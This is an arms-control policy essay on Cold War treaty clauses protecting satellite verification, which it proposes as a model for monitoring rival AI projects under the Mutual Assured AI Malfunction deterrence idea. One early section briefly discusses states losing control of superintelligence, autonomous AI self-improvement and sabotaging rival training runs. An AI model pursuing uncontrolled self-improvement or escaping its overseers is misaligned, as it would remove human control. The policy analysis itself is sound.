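# Non-interference with national technical means as a model for protecting AI-enabled intelligence

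## What are national technical means, and why would AI deterrence need them?

In the mid-1970s, American reconnaissance satellites photographed Soviet missile silos. The Soviet Union knew what the satellites were for and had promised in a treaty not to blind them. The United States had made the same promise about Soviet satellites. Both governments had accepted limits on their missiles, and each let the other check by satellite because neither would take the other's word that it was complying.

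Arms controllers call such satellites national technical means of verification, or NTM. The term covers the systems a state uses to check a treaty remotely, from outside the other side's territory. Woolf (2010), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, lists photoreconnaissance satellites, radar installations and electronic surveillance. They are "national" because each state owns its equipment and draws its own conclusions, without an international inspectorate. The phrase first appeared in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, according to SIPRI's *Verification*, a study from the Stockholm peace research institute, though the negotiators left it undefined. It has since begun to fade from American military usage. In 2019 the Federation of American Scientists noticed that an Army manual had replaced it with "National Reconnaissance Office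 overhead systems", which the manual described as sensors that support intelligence analysis. The new name is arguably more candid, since Woolf points out that both countries would run these systems even without a treaty to check, because they supply basic intelligence about the other side's forces.

The Cold War precedent comes mainly from three rounds of negotiation. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, SALT I, produced the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty limited each side's defences against ballistic missiles to two sites with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one, according to NTI, a non-proliferation organisation. The Interim Agreement limited the number of offensive missile launchers. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never brought into force, again limited numbers and also restricted changes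 to the weapons themselves. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required each party to eliminate its intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles and have none afterwards (Article I, printed in the Los Angeles Times, 1987). All these agreements included a non-interference clause, a promise not to interfere with the other side's NTM when they were used to verify compliance. New START, the US-Russian treaty of 2010, kept the clause, and Gleason and Riesbeck warned in *Noninterference with National Technical Means*, before that treaty expired, that the formal ban would end with it.

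### Monitoring, verification and targeting

Monitoring means collecting and analysing information about a rival's activity. Verification means using that information to judge whether the rival is keeping to an agreed limit. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* places that judgement at the political level, and Woolf calls it more political than technical.

In the early 1980s the United States detected a large early-warning radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new radars of this type only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, where they could warn of an attack but could not guide interceptors across the interior. Krasnoyarsk is deep inland. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and offered a definition of "periphery" that would have allowed the site. Podvig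 and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, think that Soviet planners chose the site for convenience and that the radar was unsuitable for managing a missile defence anyway. The Reagan administration still pressed the matter, starting in 1983 in the treaty's consultative commission, partly because it had just announced its own missile defence programme and the accusation helped it against domestic opponents. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance.

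Monitoring had shown that the radar existed, and nobody doubted it. The years of argument were about what the treaty meant, whether the breach mattered and what to do about it.

Militaries can also use NTM to gather targeting intelligence, which is information detailed and current enough to plan or carry out a physical or cyber attack on a particular object. An analyst checking a limit on launchers needs to count silos, while a planner preparing to destroy them needs their exact positions, some idea of how well they would withstand a blast, and the location of the command post that controls them. As Woolf notes, verification usually requires narrower information than intelligence work in general. But a photograph used to count silos also helps locate them, so the state being photographed cannot reveal the count alone.

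### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

AI has revived the problem of watching a dangerous rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way for great powers to restrain one another's AI programmes. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

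*Superintelligence Strategy* defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that builds it first and keeps control of it may gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, enough to undo even nuclear deterrence. If the state loses control, it endangers everyone, including its own population. The paper argues that a rival has grounds to fear either outcome, so it will threaten to disable the project and, if the threat fails, carry it out. The methods range from quietly tampering with a model's training to launching missile strikes on datacentres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear balance in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in reply.

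MAIM is meant to deter bids for dominance and to leave everyday AI alone. The clearest case of what Hendrycks and his co-authors call a destabilizing AI project is an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research and development in which AI systems design their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at about 100 times human pace. Even if the copies' overlapping work sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They do not count AI that merely assists human researchers as a recursion, and they want states to spare datacentres that only run consumer services.

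All of this presupposes that a state can tell which kind of project its rival is running. This is where MAIM least resembles MAD. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAD works by retaliation and MAIM by preemption. A state retaliates after an event that nobody could miss, but it must preempt before the dangerous system exists, so it has to decide whether to act based on what it knows about an unfinished project inside a rival's facilities.

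Without that knowledge, the scheme fails in two ways. A state that can hide a recursion has little to fear from a threat of sabotage, so the threat stops deterring it. A state that knows little about its rival's work may attack a harmless project, or attack early because it does not expect a second warning. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues objected that MAIM could lead to premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could push states "toward early or miscalculated escalation", but answer that it would do so in any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That seems a fair reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but MAIM still depends on good intelligence, and they say themselves that the framework should keep rival projects visible to each other. How visible such projects can be is disputed.

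Hendrycks and colleagues list two ways of getting the information, unilateral espionage and multilateral verification. Espionage needs nobody's permission, and they think a single unpatched flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough at most AI companies. Verification needs the watched state's cooperation. For example, an AI system might inspect code on site and report only whether the facility is building a forbidden kind of model. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand such inspections.

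Cold War NTM do not fit neatly under either heading. A reconnaissance satellite collects information unilaterally, as a wiretap does, and no one on the ground consented to any particular photograph. Yet from 1972 the state being photographed had formally agreed not to interfere with the satellite. An AI counterpart would be information-gathering that a state does for itself and that its rival has agreed not to obstruct. It is much harder, however, to imagine a government promising to tolerate phone hacking, because a hacked phone is well inside its borders and a satellite is outside them.

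### From sensor to report

The watching side also uses AI. In AI-enabled intelligence, AI systems sort, detect, translate, combine or assess what sensors and other sources collect. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which turns satellite and aerial imagery into intelligence, has described its methods in enough detail to follow a single image through them.

Suppose NGA wants to monitor a large building site where a rival may be putting up a datacentre. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes a planned service that would continuously give the people who task satellites options for what to photograph next, based on where the satellites are, what the agency routinely needs and what has just happened. Once a satellite has taken the image and sent it down, NGA Maven, the agency's computer-vision programme, finds and labels the objects in it, which here might be cooling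 equipment or a new electrical substation, and directs analysts to anything abnormal in near real time. A second programme, ASPEN, automates more of the routine analysis and is meant to establish the normal pattern of activity at a known place so that departures from it stand out. An analyst then compares the flagged change with other sources and writes the report.

Sometimes no analyst is involved in that last step. In June 2025 the agency's then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described intelligence products labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) that reach senior commanders and the president. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported that the label indicates whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the result, or both. Whitworth added that targeting and warning may still need a human to double-check.

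The volume of data is driving this. NGA already receives more than its analysts can process, and it expects the amount to as much as triple within five to ten years. But automated analysis depends on comparable frames, according to a Russian trade-press article on a speech by Whitworth's successor, *Глава Национального агентства геопространственной разведки США заявила, что «эпоха карт и разрешения»* (2026). If the camera angle, the light or the sensor's calibration drifts from one pass to the next, the software cannot distinguish a real change on the ground from an artefact of the image, which leads to false alarms and misses. The division between sensor and analysis may not last either. Lebanon24's *هل يعيد الذكاء الاصطناعي تصميم الأقمار التجسسية؟*, relaying a report in SpaceNews, says a senior official of the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs American spy satellites,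 raised the possibility of designing them for algorithms instead of human eyes. The article also describes a trend toward more processing on board. Leaving the satellite alone was most of what an analyst needed from the other side in 1972, but it would protect only part of such a system.

The same tools find targets. According to a speaker quoted in Breaking Defense (2025), a 20-person cell at Fort Bragg recently used NGA Maven and a separate data-fusion package called Maven Smart System to match a targeting operation that took 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. A rival that learns it is being observed with such software can hardly be sure whether the purpose is monitoring or targeting.

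### Two questions, and a gap in the analogy

It is unclear whether protecting this kind of monitoring from interference by rivals requires an explicit promise like the one made in 1972, or whether states will tolerate it without one. It is also unclear whether anyone can separate it from targeting intelligence, since a regime based on the threat of sabotage requires knowing both whether to strike and where.

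The Cold War answers do not transfer directly, because the old clauses served treaties with agreed limits and a bare deterrence regime has none. Woolf calls treaty language the core of a verification regime, since it defines which activities comply and therefore what analysts should look for. Without the treaty rule that such radars be on a country's periphery, the Krasnoyarsk radar would not have been a violation. Under MAIM in its simplest form, a state can expect to lose its project if any rival believes that the project poses an unacceptable risk. Rivals can monitor the state, but without agreed limits they cannot verify its compliance, and the state cannot prove it. A promise to protect information-gathering "for verification" would have no fixed meaning, because almost anything about a rival's AI industry might bear on whether it poses an unacceptable risk.

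Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that MAIM does have a red line, the intelligence recursion. But one side can announce a red line without the other accepting it as a limit, and Hendrycks and Khoja also defend some ambiguity about such lines as useful to deterrence. Their better answer is that only the minimal versions of MAIM do without new treaties, while the more stable ones add verification and enforcement. If states did agree on limits, the precedent of 1972 would fit much better. That agreement looks some way off. In September 2026 the Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* described America and China as at odds over how to make AI safer. Even without an agreement, a state that is not attempting a recursion has some reason to let itself be watched, since a rival that can see an ordinary commercial service has less reason to sabotage it. But there is no agreed standard for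 how much the rival needs to see.

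## What did the treaties forbid?

The negotiators of 1972 agreed that each side would watch the other with whatever equipment it had, and that neither would interfere with the other's equipment or hide from it. They set no standard for how much a rival needs to see. Article XII of the ABM Treaty (1972) sets out these rules in three short paragraphs. Article V of the Interim Agreement (1972) repeats them with only the name of the agreement changed, and most later clauses are variations on the same text.

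### The three paragraphs of 1972

Under the article's first sentence, each party "shall use" the NTM "at its disposal" to provide assurance of compliance. This is worded as an obligation, but in effect it is a permission, since both governments would have run their satellites anyway. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes the clauses as having legalized surveillance by satellite and similar means. That is close, because the Soviet Union could hardly agree that both sides would photograph missile silos and then call the photographs illegal. However, the 1972 text never mentions a right, whereas the INF Treaty uses the word for on-site inspections.

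The phrase "at its disposal" meant that the two sides did not need to have equal equipment or pool their data. It also did not limit them to a fixed list of equipment, so a satellite launched in 1976 had the same protection as one already in orbit when Nixon and Brezhnev signed.

The permission had two limits, the first of which concerned purpose. The article covers only NTM used to verify the treaty in question, and the ABM Treaty dealt only with missile defences, so a satellite used to count Soviet tanks fell outside the text. This limit was hard to exploit against a satellite, because the same camera might photograph a tank park and a radar site on one pass, and nobody could blind it to the tanks alone. To use the loophole, a government would have needed a target with no verification role.

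A party also had to use its NTM in keeping with "generally recognized principles of international law", but the negotiators did not list those principles. When the same words reappeared in START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, the American government gave one example of such a principle, a state's right not to have its airspace violated. Satellites pass above national airspace, and ships and ground stations can listen from outside it. A spy plane over Soviet territory, like the U-2 shot down in 1960, would have had no claim to protection.

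In the non-interference clause, each party promised "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification of the other Party", provided those means were operating within those two limits. The treaties did not define interference. The American government read the START I clause, which copies the ABM Treaty's word for word, as a ban on destroying, blinding, jamming or otherwise interfering with the equipment. The clause protected only the other party's own NTM. Read literally, it did not cover a third country's satellite or a commercial one, even if the American government was buying the images.

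Covering a missile with a tarpaulin does not interfere with the satellite overhead, so the negotiators added a separate promise not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by NTM. Concealment breached this promise only if it was deliberate and impeded verification. A state could still hide things that the treaty did not limit, because hiding them did not impede verification. A factory roof that hid missiles from view was not deliberate concealment if it was built to keep out the rain.

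The last sentence of the article also protected existing practices, stating that the ban on concealment "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". This mattered most for submarines. The Interim Agreement allowed the United States up to 44 modern missile submarines with 710 launchers and the Soviet Union up to 62 with 950, so each side had to count the other's boats. A shipyard that had always fitted out submarines under cover could argue that it was free to continue. In a unilateral statement on 20 May 1972, six days before the signing, the American delegation stressed the importance that Washington attached to Article V, particularly for "fitting out or berthing submarines". The statement put the Soviet side on notice but was not binding on either country.

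The sentence also gave no date for "current." SALT II repeated it unchanged in 1979, so a lawyer could have argued that any cover adopted since 1972 was by then current practice.

### What the negotiators left open

The missing definition of NTM had legal consequences beyond Article XII. One of the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) that accompanied the ABM Treaty restricted large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can track many objects at once. It limited a radar's "potential", calculated by multiplying its mean emitted power in watts by its antenna area in square metres, to three million. A radar emitting 10 kilowatts from a 300-square-metre antenna would be exactly at the limit. Neither side could deploy a radar above it except where the treaty specifically allowed one, for tracking objects in space, or "for use as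 national technical means of verification". Because the two sides had not agreed on what an NTM was, a government could exempt a radar by calling it one. The Soviet defence of the Krasnoyarsk radar relied on the exemption for tracking objects in space.

Leaving "national technical means" undefined was convenient in 1972, when neither government publicly admitted to running reconnaissance satellites. By the time of START I, the American government was willing to give examples: reconnaissance satellites, ships and aircraft that watch missile tests, and ground stations such as its radar on Shemya Island in Alaska. But this was only the American explanation, and the treaty itself still did not define the term.

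The clause did not cover human spies because they are not technical means. A microphone inside a Soviet ministry is technical, but somebody has to enter the country and break its laws to plant it. That makes it hard to fit under the condition about international law, though lawyers dispute how far that law forbids peacetime spying. The clause suited collection from space, from the open sea and from a state's own or its allies' territory, but did very little to protect collection from anywhere closer.

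There was also no penalty for a breach. The ABM Treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides could raise complaints, including questions of "unintended interference" with NTM. SALT II would have added unintended impeding of verification to the commission's tasks. The word "unintended" allowed an accused government to stop jamming a satellite and call it an accident. The commission could only "consider" such questions and had no power to decide who was right. If talks failed, the injured party could leave the treaty on six months' notice, after declaring that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. Withdrawal was a drastic response to the blinding of one satellite camera, but neither the ABM Treaty nor the Interim Agreement provided a milder one.

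### Listening to missile tests

A missile on a test flight radios measurements from its instruments to engineers on the ground. These signals are called telemetry, and anyone in range with a suitable antenna can record them too.

Telemetry became important for verification when SALT II (1979) added limits on the missiles themselves to the existing kind of limit on launchers, which satellites can photograph. For example, the treaty allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). A missile counted as new if it differed from those already tested by more than five percent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, among other criteria. Throw-weight is the weight of the warheads, the mechanism that releases them and any decoys. A photograph will not reveal a six percent change in throw-weight, but telemetry on the missile's acceleration may.

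Article XV of SALT II repeats the three paragraphs of 1972, and the new rules are in the agreed statements attached to it. The two sides defined deliberate concealment, almost circularly, as measures carried out deliberately to hinder or impede verification by NTM. More usefully, they confirmed that the ban covered testing, including attempts to hide which missile went with which launcher. They prohibited shelters over ICBM silos if these impeded verification. They also made an exception for testing penetration aids, the devices that help warheads get past missile defences.

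The parties compromised on telemetry. Each could transmit its test data however it liked, including in encrypted form. But neither could deliberately deny telemetry to the other, by encryption or any other means, "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

The rule required the monitoring side to prove that hidden information was relevant, but only the testing side knew what it was hiding. An American analyst who picked up a scrambled channel could not tell whether it carried throw-weight data or guidance data that the treaty did not cover. To complain convincingly, Washington would have had to explain which measurements it had been reading before, and so disclose what its antennas could pick up.

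The rule also never became binding treaty law. On 3 January 1980, less than seven months after the signing, President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering SALT II, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The two governments still argued about Soviet encryption.

The START I negotiators dropped relevance as the criterion. Article X, as reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*, required the testing side to take measurements on board during every flight test of an ICBM or submarine-launched missile and broadcast all of them. It banned encryption, jamming and narrow beams that only a few receivers could pick up. It also banned encapsulation, or recording the data in a capsule for later recovery instead of transmitting it. After the flight, the testing side had to hand over tapes of the broadcast and information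 to help the other side interpret them.

Each side could exempt up to eleven flight tests a year from the bans on encryption and encapsulation. A flight that used both methods counted as two. No more than four of the eleven could involve any one type of missile that had ever flown with a "self-contained dispensing mechanism", the device that releases several warheads one after another. A monitor could now count the encrypted flights instead of having to show that encryption mattered. The testing side still chose which properties of the missile to measure, which left a gap.

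START I had required the two sides to share telemetry tapes from every test, but under New START they exchanged only some telemetry on selected launches. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) describes the whole monitoring regime as less costly and complex than START I's, though the provisions on national technical means survived.

### Opening the roofs

In 1972, each side promised to leave the other's satellites alone and refrain from hiding things, but neither had to make itself easier to see. SALT II began to change that, mostly through rules about appearance. A version of a heavy bomber that could not carry out a heavy bomber's mission had to have "functionally related observable differences", visible features that showed this and that the other side could check by NTM. The Soviet Union agreed to give 31 Myasishchev tanker aircraft such features within six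 months of the treaty's entry into force. SALT II also mentioned "cooperative measures" to make NTM more effective, but left them to the parties' discretion.

The negotiators wrote the counting rules to suit satellites too. Cameras cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. So if either side had tested a type of launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher, whatever was in it. The rule overcounted on purpose, so that the treaty could limit hidden warheads by limiting launchers that NTM could observe.

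Mobile missiles were harder to monitor because they moved around and were kept in sheds. Article XII of the INF Treaty (1987) kept the non-interference clause but rewrote the ban on concealment. It dropped the word "deliberate", which removed the need to prove a motive. It also replaced the exemption for current building practices with one for cover that went with normal training, maintenance and operations within a deployment area, including "environmental shelters" for missiles and launchers. Roofed sheds were therefore legal, and the other side needed some way to see into them.

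Either party could ask the other to display the missiles at a particular base for road-mobile ballistic missiles with a range above 5,500 kilometres. Within six hours of the request, the host had to open the roofs of all the launcher shelters there and bring out every missile on its launcher. The missiles had to stay in plain view until twelve hours after the request. Each side could make six such requests in a calendar year, for one base at a time. It could time a request so that a satellite would pass overhead between the sixth hour and the twelfth.

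The INF Treaty did not limit the missiles on display because their range was above its ceiling. Presumably the worry was that a banned missile might be hidden in a shed meant for a permitted one. The duty to open the roofs was written to apply to both sides, but in practice it applied only to the Soviet Union, since the United States had no road-mobile ICBMs in service. It would end when a treaty on strategic arms entered into force or after three years, whichever came first. The INF Treaty took effect in June 1988 and START I only in December 1994, so the duty lapsed in mid-1991 and nothing replaced it for more than three years.

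START I brought the displays back and extended them to rail-mobile missiles and heavy bombers. Each side could make seven requests a year, but no more than two for the same base or parking site. The host had twelve hours to prepare, twice as long as before, and had to keep the weapons in the open until eighteen hours after the request. A single request could cover no more than a tenth of the other side's deployed road-mobile launchers. Other articles limited each base area for these launchers to five square kilometres and ten launchers, so analysts knew where to look and how many to expect.

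From the 1980s the treaties added data exchanges and on-site inspections to confirm the information from NTM, which still supplied most of it, according to Woolf. Under the INF Treaty, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked what came out of the gate. START I dealt with interference with inspectors in a separate part, so its non-interference clause still protected only equipment used to monitor from a distance, as it had in 1972. Article X of New START kept the basic promises on lawful use, interference and concealment.

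### Were the clauses only for two?

All of these agreements were between Washington and Moscow. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors think that NTM protection in general has been bilateral. They used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University that holds 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties, dated 1959 to 2015. The database contains ten clauses on non-interference with NTM and seven bans on concealment, and they report that all seventeen are bilateral. They infer that a multilateral AI treaty protecting NTM "would be novel".

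Two well-known treaties from the same period suggest otherwise. In 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, 22 states in all, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. Article XV gives each party the right to use "national or multinational technical means of verification". It forbids interference with another party's means and concealment that impedes them, with an exemption for normal training, maintenance and operations much like the one in the INF Treaty.

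The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is open to every state. Article IV allows parties to use information from NTM on the usual condition that they do so consistently with international law, and it adds a reference to respect for sovereignty. Parties must not interfere with NTM that meet this condition. The article also preserves their right to protect sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty, which the 1972 text does not. It therefore bans interference with NTM but contains no general ban on concealment.

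It is not clear why the Uppsala count missed these. Andersson Sundén and colleagues discuss the test ban's monitoring network in the same article, so they can hardly have overlooked that treaty. Perhaps the database excludes clauses of treaties that never took effect, or classifies "national or multinational" means separately. Either way, the finding is true only of how the database classifies treaties. Most NTM clauses have been bilateral, and the ones that governments relied on for decades were between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. But a multilateral clause would have legal precedent, and drafters could start from the CFE text.

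### What is in force now

Each clause protected NTM only for verifying compliance with its own treaty, so the protection ended when the treaty did, and little of it was left by October 2026.

| Agreement | NTM clause | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement (1972) | Article V | Five-year term ended in October 1977 |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Article XII | Ended in June 2002, after the United States withdrew |
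| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | Article II | Renews every five years unless a party gives notice |
| SALT II (1979) | Article XV | Never entered into force |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Article XII | Lapsed on 2 August 2019 |
| CFE Treaty (1990) | Article XV | Russia withdrew in November 2023, and NATO members suspended their participation |
| START I (1991) | Article IX | Expired in December 2009 |
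| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | Article IV | Never entered into force |
| New START (2010) | Article X | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

The INF Treaty lapsed six months after the United States, citing Russian violations, gave notice of withdrawal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. That left New START as the only treaty between the two countries that limited their main nuclear forces. It was in force from 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *New START*. Even if Washington and Moscow informally agreed to stay within its numerical limits, they would still have to renew the promise in Article X not to interfere with NTM.

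Gleason and Riesbeck's warning about the end of New START was almost right, but an older promise not to interfere with NTM may still be in force. It is in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbids underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons but does not ban concealment. The treaty took effect in December 1990 and renews every five years unless one party gives notice six months before a period ends. Unless one of them gave notice before the December 2025 renewal, the promise still binds the United States and Russia. A companion treaty of 1976 on peaceful nuclear explosions contains a similar promise.

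The surviving clause, like the older ones, protects NTM only for a stated purpose, in this case checking the size of underground explosions. That mainly covers seismic stations, and it covers satellites insofar as they watch test sites. An American lawyer could argue that a satellite which photographs the Russian test site on Novaya Zemlya is protected for its whole orbit, because blinding it anywhere might damage its ability to watch the site. A Russian lawyer could reply that a satellite over a missile base is not verifying a test ban. In 1972 the two governments had little need for this argument, because the treaties they had just signed covered both missile launchers and missile defences.

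China was not a party to any of the bilateral agreements or to the CFE Treaty. China and the United States both signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it, and it cannot enter into force until they and several other named states do. No NTM clause in force therefore binds the United States and China to each other. Any legal protection that either country's satellites have from the other has to come from the general law of space and radio communications, which was not written with verification in mind.

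## Did rivals keep to the ban on interference?

There is no public evidence that the United States or the Soviet Union ever destroyed or disabled the other's reconnaissance satellites. After 1972 they argued mostly about concealment, and they settled many of these disputes in private. It is harder to say how much the non-interference clause contributed to this restraint, because both sides had already left the satellites alone for about ten years when negotiators wrote it.

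### Toleration before the treaties

The Soviet Union at first used force against American reconnaissance. On 1 May 1960 it shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the Urals and captured the pilot, after which Eisenhower stopped the flights over Soviet territory. That August the United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite, which flew above Soviet airspace and out of reach of Soviet missiles.

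Moscow objected to the satellites too. An NRO document released in 2018 mentions several private Soviet protests in 1961 and early 1962. According to *The Partnership*, a NASA history, the Soviet scientist Anatoly Blagonravov briefly raised spy satellites when he met NASA's Hugh Dryden in New York in March 1962 to discuss working together in space. Dryden replied that he had authority to discuss only technical matters. In June the Soviet Union submitted a draft declaration to the United Nations committee on outer space. It would have made gathering intelligence on other countries by satellite incompatible with the peaceful aims of space exploration.

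President Kennedy worried that American diplomats might bargain away the reconnaissance satellites in talks about something else. In May 1962 he issued *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156*, which warned that talks on disarmament and outer space raised the question of satellite reconnaissance. The resulting committee included members from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA, NASA and elsewhere. According to a summary in the NRO's *NSAM 156 Committee*, it produced 18 policy points, including that the United States should keep its freedom to operate the satellites unilaterally. At this stage Washington cared more about avoiding limits on its own satellites than about getting a Soviet promise not to interfere with them.

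The National Security Council took up the policy that July. According to the State Department's *Record of Action at the 502d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), American officials were to maintain that outer space was as free as the high seas, and to say "observation" instead of "reconnaissance" in public where they could. The legal case in the council's *NSC Action 2454* rested partly on the fact that nobody had objected to photography by astronauts or by the Tiros weather satellites, which arguably made photographic satellites of any kind permissible. The council conceded a "difference in the degree of performance", but this understated the difference, since Tiros photographed clouds. The Soviet Union had also been objecting in private to reconnaissance satellites.

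Soviet objections faded in the autumn of 1963. The usual explanation is that Moscow now had spy satellites of its own, and the timing roughly fits. The first to reach orbit, Kosmos 4, flew in April 1962, two months before the Soviet draft at the United Nations, so having one did not immediately change the Soviet position. But by late 1963 the flights were becoming routine. Neither the UN declaration on outer space that December nor the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 mentioned reconnaissance. In 1964 Khrushchev offered to show William Benton, a visiting former US senator, Soviet satellite photographs of military bases.

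### The commission in Geneva

From 1973, if the United States or the Soviet Union suspected the other of hiding something, it could complain to the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), which the ABM Treaty had created for such questions. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and a staff of advisers to Geneva. *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, describes the members as senior military, diplomatic, scientific and intelligence experts. They met at least twice a year, either commissioner could ask for an extra session, and neither could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

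Much of what outsiders know about the commission comes from a secret hearing in September 1979, which the government declassified six weeks later as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The witnesses included Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, and Sidney Graybeal, who held the post until 1976. An American complaint began when intelligence analysts noticed something odd. An interagency group reviewed the evidence, and the president decided whether to raise it. An intelligence officer then went to Geneva with the delegation to make sure the diplomats did not reveal how the United States knew. Graybeal said he could recall no case in which this secrecy had kept Washington from making its argument.

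The commission worked at its best in a dispute about silos. In 1973 the United States saw the Soviet Union building unfamiliar silos at several missile sites. If they were for missiles, they broke the Interim Agreement's freeze on new launchers. The Soviets said the silos were hardened launch-control posts, and eventually laid out pieces of the equipment where American satellites could photograph them. The United States closed the matter in early 1977.

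The Soviet Union sometimes admitted violations. It had agreed to dismantle old missile launchers within four months as new submarines went to sea, but by early 1976 it had missed the deadline for 41 of them. It admitted this before the United States could complain, and promised to finish the overdue work by June and send no more submarines to sea until then. Graybeal called this the only clear violation he knew of. It broke only the procedures the commission had drawn up, since the old launchers could no longer fire.

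Both commissioners thought the process worked because it was private. Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Soviet officials were as preoccupied with stopping Americans from calling them liars and cheats around the world as Americans were with catching them cheating. In a closed room, the Soviet officials would put up with almost any language. The commissioners' praise needs some discounting because they were defending an institution they had run, but they could point to specific activities that had stopped after a complaint.

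### Nets and shelters

Soviet concealment was one of those activities. During 1974 the United States saw a substantial increase in measures that hid Soviet strategic weapons programmes. American officials judged that the concealment had not yet prevented them from checking compliance with the 1972 agreements, but feared that it would if it kept growing, and told the Soviet side so. By early 1975 they had concluded that it was no longer expanding.

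Critics were less satisfied. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a paper the CIA released in 2010, refers to a "massive" Soviet effort at camouflage and concealment since 1972. Both accounts can be true, because concealment that has stopped growing may still be extensive, and the 1972 text allowed a good deal of it.

In early 1977 American satellites found a large net over a missile silo at a Soviet test range. Soviet crews were converting the silo, and the United States argued that the net could hide an illegal increase in the silo's size. The Soviet Union denied that the Interim Agreement applied to the activity, but then took the net down.

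The United States also used covers. Since 1962 its crews had put shelters of 300 or 700 square feet over Minuteman missile silos while working on them, and in 1973 they began using prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet. Four to twelve of the 1,000 Minuteman silos had these larger shelters at any given time, and each shelter stayed in place for ten days to four weeks, depending on the weather. The Soviet Union complained that this was deliberate concealment. The United States replied that the shelters were there to keep out the weather.

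That was probably true, and it was a reasonable defence under a clause that covered only deliberate hiding. The exemption for current practices was a weaker one, because the big shelters came into use after the signing. Graybeal, who dismissed most Soviet complaints as attempts to even the score, considered this one legitimate. In 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half. The Soviet side said they were still in the way, and in November 1978 it added that they made Minuteman III, which carried several warheads, harder to distinguish from the single-warhead Minuteman II. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and the two sides wrote a ban on such covers into SALT II the following month.

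### Scrambled signals and lost listening posts

The commission had less success with telemetry, the radio signals from missile tests. There was little to complain about before SALT II. In a report printed with the 1979 hearing, the State Department responded to allegations in the press by saying that Soviet encoding had not impeded verification of the Interim Agreement. The problems began with SALT II's partial ban on encryption.

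Graybeal expected this to become one of the most sensitive and dangerous subjects for the commission, because of what an American complaint could give away. He still thought the negotiators had been smart to keep the wording vague, since that gave the United States more room to object.

The United States objected repeatedly once the Reagan administration took office, but the Soviet Union kept encrypting its missile telemetry. After the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, Reagan complained in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* that another year of intensive effort had failed to correct Soviet noncompliance. Graybeal's preference for vagueness looks like a mistake in hindsight, since a vague rule also gave the Soviet Union more room to refuse. The dispute eased only with the stricter rules of START I.

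By then American intelligence collection had also suffered losses. In 1977 a court convicted Christopher Boyce, who worked for the contractor TRW, of passing on secrets about satellites that intercepted signals. In 1978 William Kampiles, a former CIA employee, sold a Soviet agent the manual for the KH-11, the newest American photographic satellite, for $3,000. In early 1979 the CIA lost two listening posts near the Soviet border because of the Iranian revolution. The posts had picked up telemetry from missiles launched from the Baikonur test site in Kazakhstan.

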